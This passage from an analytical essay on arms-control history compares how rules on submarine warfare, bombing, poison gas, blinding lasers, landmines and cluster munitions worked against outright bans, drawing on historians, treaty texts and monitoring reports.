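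Germany also found legal arguments in the rule's exceptions. A merchant ship lost its protection if it actively resisted a search, and the Germans argued that a ship with a gun and orders to report submarines by radio was practically a warship. The American officers thought this argument was partly sincere and partly convenient. They believed the treaty had made effective submarine warfare against commerce impossible and that Germany was eager to escape the treaty.

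The United States, which had favored abolition in 1930, did not try to follow the rule. According to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, Admiral Harold Stark ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan at 5:52 p.m. Eastern time on December 7, 1941. A book on the decision by Joel Ira Holwitt, an American submarine officer, disputes that it came from anger over Pearl Harbor that morning, and StrategyPage's *Book Review* finds the case convincing. A joint Army and Navy committee later credited American submarines with sinking 1,113 Japanese merchant ships, totaling nearly 4.8 million tons.

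Those sinkings became awkward for the victors in 1946, when they tried Dönitz at Nuremberg. The defense sent written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American fleet in the Pacific. According to Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz*, the defense wanted to prove that the American navy had interpreted the London agreement exactly as the German navy had. Nimitz replied that American submarines attacked merchant ships without warning in announced war zones, except for hospital ships and ships with safe conduct. He said they generally did not rescue survivors when doing so would put the submarine at undue risk or interfere with its mission.

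The tribunal found that Dönitz had broken the law of submarine warfare but said that his ten-year sentence did not rest on those breaches, citing Nimitz's answers and a British order of May 1940 to sink ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The judges upheld the rule but declined to punish anyone for breaking it. The rule formally remains in force, and Tonga and Fiji took it over from Britain as late as 1971 and 1973.

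We can't tell whether Britain's proposal to abolish submarines would have done better, because no conference adopted it, and the states that refused it in peacetime might well have evaded it. The closest test is the Treaty of Versailles, which forbade Germany to have submarines after 1919. Germany kept its designers in practice through a front company in the Netherlands, and in 1935 Britain agreed to let it build submarines again. Germany went to war in 1939 with 57 of them. The ban kept a major power almost without submarines for some fifteen years, which no rule on use could have done. But the victors had imposed it on a defeated enemy, and it ended when they stopped insisting on it.

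### From a ban on balloons to rules for bombers

In 1899 the first Hague conference banned dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons, but only for five years, because delegates expected that someone would soon build a balloon that could be steered and aimed. The ban barely restricted armies, since balloons were then of little use for bombing.

By 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation, so they opposed renewing the ban. Britain had refused to ratify the original ban but now wanted it extended, because it worried that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. Too few major powers accepted the renewal for it to matter. The second Hague conference instead amended its rules on land warfare, which already protected undefended towns, to cover attack "by whatever means." A temporary ban on bombing thus gave way to a rule that allowed it as long as the target was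 not an undefended town.

The condition was weak, because a town with troops or guns in it counted as defended. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an airplane in 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire. In the First World War, Germany's 51 airship raids and 27 airplane raids on Britain killed about 1,400 people in total.

In 1923, a commission of jurists drafted the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which prohibited bombing to terrorize civilians and allowed attacks only on military objectives, defined as those whose destruction would bring a clear military advantage. An air force had to abstain from attacking such a target if it could not do so without indiscriminately bombing civilians. Near the front, however, it could bomb a town if it reasonably presumed that the troops there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. No government adopted the rules.

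Governments considered abolition again at the League of Nations disarmament conference, which opened in 1932. President Hoover proposed to scrap every bomber. Some delegates objected that a country could convert its airliners into bombers, so the ban would favor whoever had the most civil aircraft. Britain wanted to prohibit bombing except for policing "outlying regions," meaning parts of its empire. The talks had failed by 1934. Neither the submarine ban nor the bomber ban was adopted, so whether either could have worked was never tested.

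### Restraint and its end, 1939 to 1945

When war broke out in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the governments involved not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw heavily and justified the attack under the 1907 rule because Warsaw had defenses. Scharre and Lamberth call the argument technically true but the bombing a clear violation of the law's spirit. They suspect that Poland's inability to hit back mattered more than the legal argument.

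Germany was more careful against Britain, which could hit back. Hitler ordered the air force to attack only military and industrial targets and reserved the decision on terror raids for himself. Britain at first avoided targets on land. In May 1940, German bombers killed about a thousand people in Rotterdam, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths. Britain then began to bomb railways, oil plants and factories in German cities. On August 24, several German crews got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Germany began the Blitz, and neither side returned to its earlier restraint. By the end of the war, more than 20 German cities were at least 40 percent destroyed, according to the Royal Air Force's own estimate.

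Bombers were another weapon that armed forces could not use within the rules. While Britain was ostensibly aiming only at military targets, a 1941 government study found that just one in three of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. An air force that inaccurate could obey the 1923 rules only by not bombing. Scharre and Lamberth add that limits on bombing were a matter of degree, so each side could believe that the other had broken them first, whereas the same governments kept to the simpler rule of not using gas.

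The rules for submarines and bombers failed for different reasons. Submarines had to surface to give a warning, which took away their main advantage, and better engineering could do little to change that. Bombers could miss by five miles, and the accuracy their rule required was still decades away.

### "Military objective" as a defense

The main argument that the bombing rules legitimized bombing is that they gave attackers language for describing the destruction of a city as an attack on a military target in the city, and that attackers used it. Later in the Second World War, British bombers deliberately aimed at the centers of German cities, but ministers kept telling Parliament that the targets were military. In October 1943 Arthur Harris, who commanded the bombers, asked the Air Ministry to admit publicly that the purpose was to destroy German cities and kill their workers, but the ministry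 declined. In August 1945 President Truman told Americans that the first atomic bomb had fallen on Hiroshima, "a military base."

These statements show what officials thought they could defend in public, but not that the words made the bombing possible. The theory behind the bombing came from airmen such as the Italian Giulio Douhet, who wanted to attack cities directly, with poison gas as well as bombs, because he expected terrified civilians to demand peace. That theory didn't depend on the idea of a military objective and even contradicted it. The distinction between military and other targets was also older than the air rules. The 1907 rules on naval bombardment already let ships fire on military works and depots in undefended ports, so governments would probably have made much the same excuses without the 1923 draft.

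Truman's excuse that Hiroshima was a military base also suggests that a president still preferred not to admit to bombing a city for its own sake. The rules did not restrain the bombers after 1940, but they may have helped preserve the standard by which people later condemned the bombing. Von Bernstorff and Mensching's complaint about Nuremberg also makes sense only if there was a law to enforce.

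### The rules of 1977

A more hopeful view is that the failed rules gave later efforts something to build on. The historian Tami Davis Biddle describes them as a "moral trellis" that the warring states could not entirely ignore or tear down. Although no state had ever adopted the 1923 text, the League of Nations built on it in 1938 to condemn the bombing of civilians, and a Tokyo court drew on it in 1963 to rule that the atomic bombings had been illegal.

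The wording of Additional Protocol I supports this view. It limits attacks to military objectives, which it defines by the military advantage of destroying them, much as the jurists of 1923 had. It prohibits attacks whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians, and it keeps a version of the old protection for undefended towns. One new clause plainly comes from the war. It bars attackers from treating several separate targets in a city as a single large one, as air forces had done to justify bombing whole districts.

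The early rules did prepare later law, at least in the sense that its drafters reused them. It is harder to say whether the later law needed them. After the destruction of so many cities, governments would probably have written something similar from scratch, and it still took them 32 years. By 1972, American aircraft were dropping laser-guided bombs on Vietnamese bridges, so the accuracy that the protocol required of air forces had become possible. More accurate bombs made the rule easier to obey, and they also made "military objective" a more believable defense for attacks such as those on Iraq's power stations in 1991.

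## Why did bans on poison gas and blinding lasers take hold?

During the Second World War, governments that sank merchant ships without warning and burned cities almost never used their large stocks of poison gas against each other. Half a century later, states banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle. Campaigners for the laser ban drew on the history of poison gas, and the diplomats who first outlawed gas shells in 1899 cited an earlier ban on certain bullets.

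### Exploding and expanding bullets

In 1863, Russian engineers designed an exploding bullet for use against ammunition wagons. By 1867 they had modified it to explode in soft tissue, such as a human body. The bullet led to the St. Petersburg Declaration, which banned explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams, but only in wars between its parties, eventually nineteen states. Humanitarian concern may not have been the only motive, as Watts notes speculation that Russia feared an arms race it could not afford.

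Armies could get around the ban on explosive bullets by using a bullet that caused similar wounds without exploding. In the 1890s Britain began making one at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, with a soft lead core that spread on impact. The British government maintained that the dum-dum was legal because it didn't explode. At the Hague conference of 1899, other delegations compared it to the explosive bullet and adopted a ban on bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body. The British objected that they needed such bullets in colonial wars and that armies would switch to larger calibers. But the new ban applied only when its parties fought each other, so Britain could join in 1907 and still fire dum-dums at colonial peoples.

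The ban on explosive bullets therefore encouraged work on a substitute, expanding bullets, and then gave other governments an argument for banning those too. The ban on expanding bullets has lasted better. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes using them a war crime but doesn't mention explosive bullets, which several armies have adopted against light vehicles. Neither declaration stopped states from making or storing the bullets.

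### Gas shells before armies had them

The Hague conference also dealt with gas, at a time when few armies had gas shells. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* banned the use of projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The ban applied only in wars between parties and lapsed if a non-party joined the fighting. The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate, Alfred Mahan, said people had always called new weapons barbarous, but armies had adopted them anyway.

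The political scientist Richard Price points out in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the declaration banned the use of gas shells against soldiers as well as civilians. A ban that protected only civilians would have implied that armies could legitimately fire gas shells at soldiers, much as the submarine rule legitimized submarines.

The gas declaration failed in 1915. On April 22, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry more than 150 tons of chlorine over the Allied trenches. Germany's defenders argued that the declaration did not apply because cylinders were not projectiles. That argument could not excuse the gas shells that both sides later fired, as many as 66 million of them according to Watts. The shells released more than 124,000 tons of chemical agents and affected over a million soldiers. Price gives the declaration some credit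 for the restraint before Ypres, but the declaration probably deserves only a little, because armies had little gas to fire in 1914 and expected a short war.

### A promise not to strike first

After the war, the League of Nations could have regulated how armies used gas instead of banning it. In 1920 Britain raised the subject with the League's military advisers. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026) recounts that they considered gas cruel but no more so than other common weapons, provided that armies used it only against combatants. Using it against anyone else would be "barbarous and inexcusable." A treaty along those lines would have allowed gas on the battlefield. But the advisers' president conceded that nobody could confine gas to a well-defined area, and Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's architects, used that concession to keep the question open.

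The failed Washington treaty of 1922 would have banned gas warfare as well as submarine attacks on merchant ships. Three years later, at a conference on the arms trade in Geneva, the United States proposed a ban on exports of poison gas. Countries without a large chemical industry complained that they would be unable to buy gas while their rivals could still make it. The delegates also had no good way to tell war gases from chemicals used in ordinary factories. They concluded that a ban on trade would achieve little without a ban on use, and on June 17, 1925, they signed the Geneva Protocol. It prohibited chemical warfare and, at Poland's insistence, bacteriological warfare.

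The protocol left states free to develop, make and store gas. Each party made its promise only to the other parties, and many governments added reservations. France's said that the protocol would cease to bind it toward any enemy that broke the rule or whose allies did. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* concludes that the reservations and the contractual form made the protocol a no-first-use agreement. *Primary Documents* records that the United States and Japan had not ratified it by the Second World War.

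Governments kept using gas in wars against weaker opponents. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) describes how Britain gassed Bolshevik forces in 1919 and Spain used gas in Morocco in the 1920s, before the protocol took effect. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the protocol, and Japan used gas repeatedly in China from 1937. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas.

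### Why armies held back from 1939 to 1945

The main armies in Europe had plenty of gas during World War II. Germany made about 12,000 tons of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies did not have. Germany was murdering Jews with gas in extermination camps, so horror at gas can hardly explain its restraint on the battlefield. Watts calls the wartime restraint "still-unexplained," though scholars have offered several explanations.

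Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation for why the ban on poison gas took hold. In 1942 Winston Churchill publicly warned that Britain would gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet army. In 1943 the chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler, wrongly, that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too. Fear of retaliation also explains why Italy and Japan used gas against opponents that had none. But Britain and Germany could also retaliate for bombing, and they refrained from bombing each other's cities for only about a year.

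Price argues that the stigma also discouraged armies from using gas. The best evidence comes from the Pacific, where American troops were attacking Japanese soldiers in caves and bunkers, and Japan had little ability to gas American cities in return. President Roosevelt had promised in 1943 to use gas only if an enemy used it first, even though the United States was not a party to the protocol. Some American officers proposed using gas first anyway, but no president approved. This evidence is not conclusive, because until Germany surrendered in May 1945, a gas attack on Japan could have led to German gas attacks in Europe.

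Churchill's position is better evidence against the stigma explanation. In July 1944, as German flying bombs fell on London, he asked the military chiefs for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain, and called it absurd to consider morality. The chiefs advised against gas because they doubted that it would be decisive and expected Germany to retaliate.

In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compares gas with submarines and bombing and argues that military culture, meaning the habits and beliefs of each country's armed forces, predicts restraint better than the strength of the international rule does. German submariners wanted to attack trade and British airmen believed in bombing, so both pressed for fewer restrictions. Few officers promoted gas in this way, and many in the army saw it as a nuisance that slowed attacks and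 complicated supply. The comparison is useful because it looks at the same governments in the same war. However, officers may have neglected gas partly because their governments had renounced its first use, in which case the protocol deserves some of the credit Legro gives to culture.

Gas also had drawbacks. The wind could blow it back, masks protected trained troops, and an army that contaminated ground might have to cross it later. But gas could hamper even well-equipped soldiers. In an experiment Watts cites, John Kobrick and Bernard Fine found that soldiers made 17 to 23 percent more mental errors after seven hours in hot protective clothing. Gas could be especially useful to a defender. Britain planned in 1940 to spray mustard gas on any German troops who landed on its beaches, and the American general Omar Bradley later wrote that even a little gas could have made the Allies lose their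 foothold on Omaha Beach.

Fear of retaliation probably did the most to keep gas out of the war in Europe, but the protocol made that fear more effective because a ban on all gas was clearer than any limit on bombing. An army could hardly start a gas war by misjudging its target. In December 1943, German aircraft sank an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was secretly carrying mustard gas bombs, which the Allies planned to use only if Germany used gas first. The gas injured hundreds of people, but neither side took the accident as a reason to begin using gas.

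### The 1993 convention and the end of declared stocks

States banned possession of biological weapons in 1972 and of chemical weapons only in 1993. The United States and the Soviet Union had built large chemical arsenals during the Cold War, and each wanted proof that the other would destroy its own. Iraq's use of gas against Iran in the 1980s made a stronger ban more urgent, and better relations between the superpowers made inspections possible.

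The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons "under any circumstances," so they can no longer keep such weapons for retaliation. It defines a chemical weapon by the purpose for which someone holds a toxic chemical, so a factory may keep a chemical that an army may not put in a shell. This definition deals with the problem that the delegates in 1925 could not solve. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects military sites and the chemical industry.

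The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. Its members declared about 72,000 metric tons of chemical agents, nearly all of it Russian or American. Russia finished destroying its declared stock of roughly 40,000 tons in September 2017. The United States destroyed the world's last declared stock on July 7, 2023, eleven years after the convention's final deadline. Israel, Egypt and North Korea have not joined the convention, and the declared totals exclude any stocks that governments have hidden from inspectors.

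Destroying stockpiles is much stronger evidence of constraint than the restraint of 1939 to 1945, because a state that has destroyed its gas can't decide to use it in the middle of a battle. The selection effect still matters, since both superpowers had nuclear weapons and could do without gas. But the American army had not given up on it. The United States resumed production of chemical weapons in 1987, after an eighteen-year pause, and agreed to stop in 1990 as part of a deal with the Soviet Union, so the agreements ended an active program.

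### Iraq, Syria and Ukraine

Governments have broken the ban several times, and other states have responded unevenly. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983, and in March 1988 it killed as many as 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. The UN Security Council condemned the use of gas but imposed no sanctions for it at the time. Zanders credits the Geneva Protocol with giving the UN secretary-general a legal basis to investigate. In January 1989 states met in Paris and called for a new convention, which they completed within four years, but they did little to punish Iraq.

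Syria's government killed hundreds of people, and perhaps more than 1,400, with sarin near Damascus in August 2013. Under threat of American airstrikes, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals, which other countries helped destroy. But it had not declared everything. Investigators from the OPCW, which implements the convention, later blamed the Syrian air force for further attacks with sarin in 2017 and with chlorine in 2018. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical that the government could lawfully keep for other purposes, so giving up the declared stock did little to prevent chlorine attacks. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors back, and in 2025 the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites to examine.

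Most of the evidence from Ukraine concerns CS, a tear gas. The convention lets police use tear gas on crowds but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare, so a government can lawfully stock a chemical that its soldiers may not use in battle. The OPCW confirmed in 2024 that someone had used CS in Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). In July 2025, Dutch and German intelligence agencies accused Russian troops of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War.

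A Ukrainian investigation published in November 2026 blamed Russian troops for a tear-gas attack in September 2024. The OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, while Russia's envoy said the report relied on a fabricated Telegram post (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). The finding that Russia was responsible is Ukraine's own. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 such cases (UNN, *Україна передала країнам-учасницям Конвенції результати розслідування застосування рф хімічних боєприпасів*, 2026). Russia accuses Ukraine of using chloropicrin in January and April 2026 (Алешин, *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*, 2026).

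Members of the OPCW declined to reelect Russia to its executive council in 2023. Three years later, 34 countries and the European Union were still urging Russia to stop using tear gas, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot* (2026). Russia and Ukraine each deny using chemical weapons and accuse the other, so the stigma still limits what governments are willing to defend. But if Ukraine's count is even roughly right, the stigma has not stopped soldiers from routinely using tear gas.

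### Blinding lasers

In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring the use of lasers against people illegal. Most governments paid little attention because they thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts in lasers, medicine and law between 1989 and 1991. Doswald-Beck, who took part in the ICRC's campaign, recalls having to answer the objection that blinding a soldier is better than killing one. The ICRC's comparison of laser victims to soldiers blinded in the First World War helped because it linked an unfamiliar weapon to injuries that people already associated with gas.

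By 1995, a Chinese company, Norinco, was advertising a portable laser to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The American army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on a rifle and could permanently blind people up to a kilometer away. In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on ten active or dormant American laser programs, and in July, 51 members of Congress urged the Pentagon to support a ban. The United States had been the only country to openly oppose a protocol in the preparatory talks, but it changed its position on September 1.

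The protocol that states adopted in October applies to a laser designed to blind even if blinding is only one of its combat functions. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, damage enemy sensors and temporarily dazzle people. They must take feasible precautions against blinding anyone permanently, but the protocol does not cover blindness that is a side effect of lawful laser use, including use against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck sees a danger in that exception, because a laser aimed at binoculars will blind the person looking through them without damaging the glass, and this could hardly count as an accident.

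The protocol's wording might have allowed the American rifle laser, since its maker described its main purpose as jamming optical equipment. Yet on October 5, during the negotiations in Vienna, the Pentagon ordered the army to cancel the program, explaining that the United States wanted to lead by giving up lasers intended to blind people. Norinco also appears to have withdrawn its laser from the market. The American decision is good evidence of constraint because the army was close to buying the weapon and the protocol did not clearly require cancellation. But Congress had already delayed its decision on production, and Watts doubts that a blinding laser could do much that other direct-fire weapons couldn't. The ban is therefore weak evidence of whether states would give up a weapon they badly needed.

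In January 1998, Hungary became the twentieth state to ratify the protocol, which came into force six months later (*Blinding Laser Weapons Protocol*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1998). By 2015 it had 104 parties.

### Did banning use first help or delay a ban on possession?

The Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas 68 years before states agreed to ban possessing it. Zanders argues that the Protocol laid the foundation for the later treaties by making gas illegitimate. The Protocol also made stockpiles less valuable, since a government could lawfully use them only if someone else used gas first.

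But the right to retaliate gave governments a respectable reason to keep gas, and they prepared for chemical war on an enormous scale. The 1925 protocol may also have discouraged new rules. When experts met in the early 1970s to update the laws of war, they declined to take up chemical weapons, partly because they preferred to get more states to follow existing agreements such as the protocol. They also did not want to interfere with talks already under way at the United Nations, so the protocol was at most one cause of the delay.

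States probably could not have agreed to ban possession of gas in 1925. The League's military advisers had already rejected limits on peacetime production as useless, and no government had agreed to the inspections that such a ban would need. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. If states had banned possession of gas in 1925, governments that complied might have entered the Second World War unable to retaliate against those that cheated. The weaker ban, on use alone, may even have held because it let governments keep the threat of retaliation, which inspections later replaced.

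The first stage seems to have helped more than it delayed, but it did not guarantee the second. The bullet declarations never led to a ban on possession. Ten states wanted the laser protocol to prohibit production, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. The conference left production to a later meeting, and no production ban has been added since. Doswald-Beck thought in 1996 that a further ban would be unnecessary if governments respected the protocol's purpose. Scharre and Lamberth's 2022 judgment that the laser ban had worked remarkably well so far supports that view. However, the ban may have been easy to keep because few armies wanted the weapon.

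## What changed when landmines and cluster munitions were banned instead of regulated?

Antipersonnel landmines are a harder test of a ban than blinding lasers, which few armies wanted, or gas, which the superpowers could give up because they still had nuclear weapons. Armies all over the world were laying landmines when campaigners set out to abolish them. Landmines also allow the closest comparison between regulating a weapon and banning it, because governments agreed on stricter conditions for their use in May 1996, and many of the same governments signed a treaty banning them in December 1997.

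An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near it. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many submunitions do not explode on landing and then lie in fields for years, much like mines.

### Rules for a safer mine

Governments first argued about landmines and cluster munitions in the 1970s. Erickson's *Changing History?* recounts that experts at a Red Cross meeting in 1973 asked for talks on restricting or even prohibiting mines. At later meetings, governments disagreed over whether mines were inherently indiscriminate or whether self-destructing mines could solve the problem. The major powers also blamed the harm on guerrillas and less developed armies that used mines irresponsibly. If these arguments were right, better-designed mines and more responsible use would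 make a ban unnecessary.

The first rules came in 1980, in a protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It forbade armies to direct mines against civilians or lay them indiscriminately. In towns with no ground combat under way or imminent, armies could lay mines by hand only near an enemy military target or with some protection for civilians, such as signs, fences or sentries. They had to record the location of any planned minefield. If they scattered mines from aircraft or artillery, they had to record the locations accurately or use mines with a mechanism to make them harmless. The protocol did not cover ordinary civil wars, where much of the mine-laying of the 1980s took place, and Erickson notes that it was known for loopholes and limited membership.

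The 1996 amendment extended the protocol to civil wars and added technical standards. Every antipersonnel mine had to produce at least as strong a signal on a metal detector as eight grams of iron. Mines scattered from a distance had to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in ten could fail to do so. A backup, such as a battery that ran down, had to ensure that no more than one in a thousand still worked after 120 days. An army could still lay long-lived mines by hand if it marked, fenced and guarded the area and cleared it before leaving. States could delay complying with the detection and self-destruction standards for nine years.

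These standards would have made a large difference if armies had met them. An army that scattered 100,000 compliant mines would leave at most 100 working after four months, whereas most older mines would last for years. But nearly all 100,000 would be live in the first days, and a farmer who stepped on one then would be no safer than if it were an older mine.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of nongovernmental organizations formed in 1992, rejected this approach. Campaigners argued that a child can set off a mine as easily as a soldier can, however briefly the mine stays active. Fences and guards worked only if an army stayed in place, which armies in civil wars rarely do. Self-destructing mines cost more, so the rule favored rich armies and gave poorer ones little reason to give up the mines they had. It also gave manufacturers an approved product to sell. The definition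 covered only mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, so a government could claim that it excluded a mine with two purposes.

Some of these objections amount to a prediction that the protocol would license a new generation of mines. Nobody could test this properly because the ban followed nineteen months later.

### The ban of 1997

The conference that amended the protocol worked by consensus, so any government could block a ban, and some did. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate outside the UN. The United States asked for exceptions, mainly to defend South Korea, and the organizers refused. Erickson credits the campaign's success partly to retired military leaders who argued that mines were unreliable and had little strategic value. Manufacturers put up little resistance because they expected to profit more from clearing mines than from selling them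 cheaply. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines under any circumstances, or to help anyone else do so. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. The drafters dropped the word "primarily" from the definition of an antipersonnel mine and allowed no reservations. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) explains that a state at war when its six months' notice of withdrawal runs out remains bound until the war ends.

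Even this treaty left substitutes. Armies may keep mines built to destroy vehicles, and mines that a soldier sets off by remote control.

### The cluster munition ban and the weaker protocol

Seven states, led by Sweden, proposed banning cluster munitions in 1974. By 1976 they had won the support of only thirteen governments, so they dropped the idea and backed more modest proposals for regulation that seemed more likely to succeed. The 1980 convention then left cluster munitions out altogether, neither banning nor regulating them.

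Interest in restricting cluster munitions revived after NATO used them in Kosovo in 1999, and again after Israel used them in Lebanon in 2006. The United States and others proposed regulation and pointed to better fuses that would leave fewer duds. The campaigners followed the landmine example and left the UN forum. Erickson quotes two scholars who observed that the possibility of lawful use had been enough to defeat a prohibition there.

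The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans use, production, stockpiling and transfer in much the same terms as the landmine treaty, but its definition of a cluster munition excludes some advanced weapons. A weapon is excluded if it has fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy itself and to switch itself off. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which carries two such submunitions, is therefore legal under the convention.

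In 2011 the countries that had stayed out of the ban, including the United States, Russia and China, tried to pass a protocol under the 1980 convention. The draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. States could have kept using newer ones that had a safeguard such as a self-destruct device, and could have taken up to twelve years to phase out those without one. American officials said the draft would immediately prohibit more than two million of their country's munitions.

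About fifty states, led by Norway, Austria and Mexico among others, opposed the draft agreement, and it failed for lack of consensus. They objected that governments had never adopted a humanitarian weapons treaty weaker than one already in force. The agreement would have permitted newer cluster munitions, so anyone who used them could have cited it, and the stigma that the ban had begun to create would have weakened.

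Blocking the protocol was a sacrifice because it left the governments outside the ban, which held most of the world's cluster munitions, with no specific limit on using them. The protocol's opponents were betting that stigma would restrain those governments more than a weak rule would. The United States offers some evidence on that bet. In 2008 the Pentagon promised that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded, but it abandoned the promise in 2017. A treaty might have been harder to abandon, though the draft's long grace period suggests that its supporters were in no hurry to apply its limits.

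### Stocks, producers and casualties

The bans had their greatest effect on stockpiles. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of the campaign against landmines, 94 member states have destroyed more than 55 million mines, though Greece and Ukraine still hold mines years after their deadlines. Members have a better record on cluster munitions. Forty-two have destroyed everything they declared, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions (Mines Action Canada, 2026). By contrast, the 1996 protocol limited which mines a state could use but never required it to reduce its total stock.

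More than fifty countries once made antipersonnel mines. In 2025 the Monitor listed twelve that still made them or had not renounced doing so, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing them. None of the twelve has joined the ban, but China, India, Pakistan, Russia and South Korea have all joined the 1996 protocol, so these five come closest to having accepted regulation alone. Russia has been bound by that protocol since 2005 and has used mines extensively in Ukraine.

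Countries that made cluster munitions have been less likely to stop than those that made landmines. UN News (2025) reports that 18 countries have stopped producing cluster munitions, and all but Argentina have joined the ban. Another 18 still produce them or reserve the right to. Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), the companion report to Landmine Monitor, found signs of new production in four countries. Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the next edition, lists nine, including Poland, Romania and Israel.

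No country has been confirmed to have used, produced or exported cluster munitions since joining the ban on them. Members of the landmine ban have a weaker record of compliance. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying mines on their border in 2025, which Cambodia denied, and Ukraine has used mines during its war with Russia.

Some governments outside the bans changed their behavior too. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, yet Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that before 2024 it had exported no prohibited mines, made no new ones and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also became the largest funder of mine clearance. The treaty doesn't fully explain these changes, since the United States had suspended exports in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. The campaign against mines probably explains more of the early change than the treaty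 it led to.

Casualties are the hardest outcome to interpret. The Monitor recorded roughly 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. The number has since risen, to 6,279 in 2024 and at least 6,929 in 2025, according to the November 2026 edition. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that 84 percent of the victims in 2025 were civilians. Myanmar, with 1,891 casualties, and Syria, with 1,602, are both outside the ban and together accounted for half the total. Syria's figure rose by more than half because people were returning to mined land after the Assad government fell.

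These totals include casualties from unexploded shells and homemade mines as well as factory-made mines. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 casualties in 2024, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011. That increase is more worrying than the overall total because the ban was meant to take these mines out of use.

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. Humanity & Inclusion (2026) ranks this as the second-highest yearly total on record. The 2024 total was 314, but it excluded military casualties, so the true increase was probably smaller than the difference between the two totals.

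### How fair is the comparison?

The bans look much more effective than the regulations at reducing stocks and production, but they were adopted under different conditions. The landmine ban followed the end of the Cold War, a decade of evidence from Afghanistan and Cambodia, and a regulation that many people already considered a failure. Campaigners then used what they had learned to ban cluster munitions. If governments had tried to ban mines in 1980, they might well have failed, as Sweden did with cluster munitions.

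The treaties also attracted different members. A little over a hundred states have joined the 1996 protocol, while the landmine ban had 166 members at its peak. More demanding treaties don't usually attract more states, but the protocol's members include most of the great military powers and the ban's do not. Many of the ban's members had few mines or no use for them. Comparing the two groups therefore partly compares countries that wanted mines with countries that didn't.

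Finland's case avoids some of this difficulty. Its army valued mines for defending a long border with Russia, and Finland did not join the ban until 2012, more than a decade after the treaty took effect. It had destroyed a million mines by 2015 and is now trying to buy another million. Poland also joined in 2012, destroyed more than a million mines and now wants to make them again. In both countries, the ban removed weapons that the state had reason to keep and that the 1996 protocol would have let it store.

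The cluster munition ban is partial evidence against the suspicion that states ban only useless weapons. Garcia (2015), in *Humanitarian security regimes*, points out that armies recognized the military value of both landmines and cluster munitions, and that cluster munitions made up 80 percent of the American artillery arsenal. But the cluster munition ban has 112 members, fifty fewer than the landmine ban, and its definition has more exceptions. A weapon's military value seems to affect how many states accept a ban and how much it covers, without making a ban impossible.

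### Did the bans make other weapons respectable?

Cooper (2011), in *Humanitarian Arms Control and Processes of Securitization*, argues that the bans succeeded because they fitted the language Western governments were using to justify humanitarian interventions and high-technology weapons. Condemning landmines as crude and indiscriminate makes guided missiles look civilized by comparison. Cooper disputes the usual account, in which ordinary people forced humanitarian concerns on reluctant governments.

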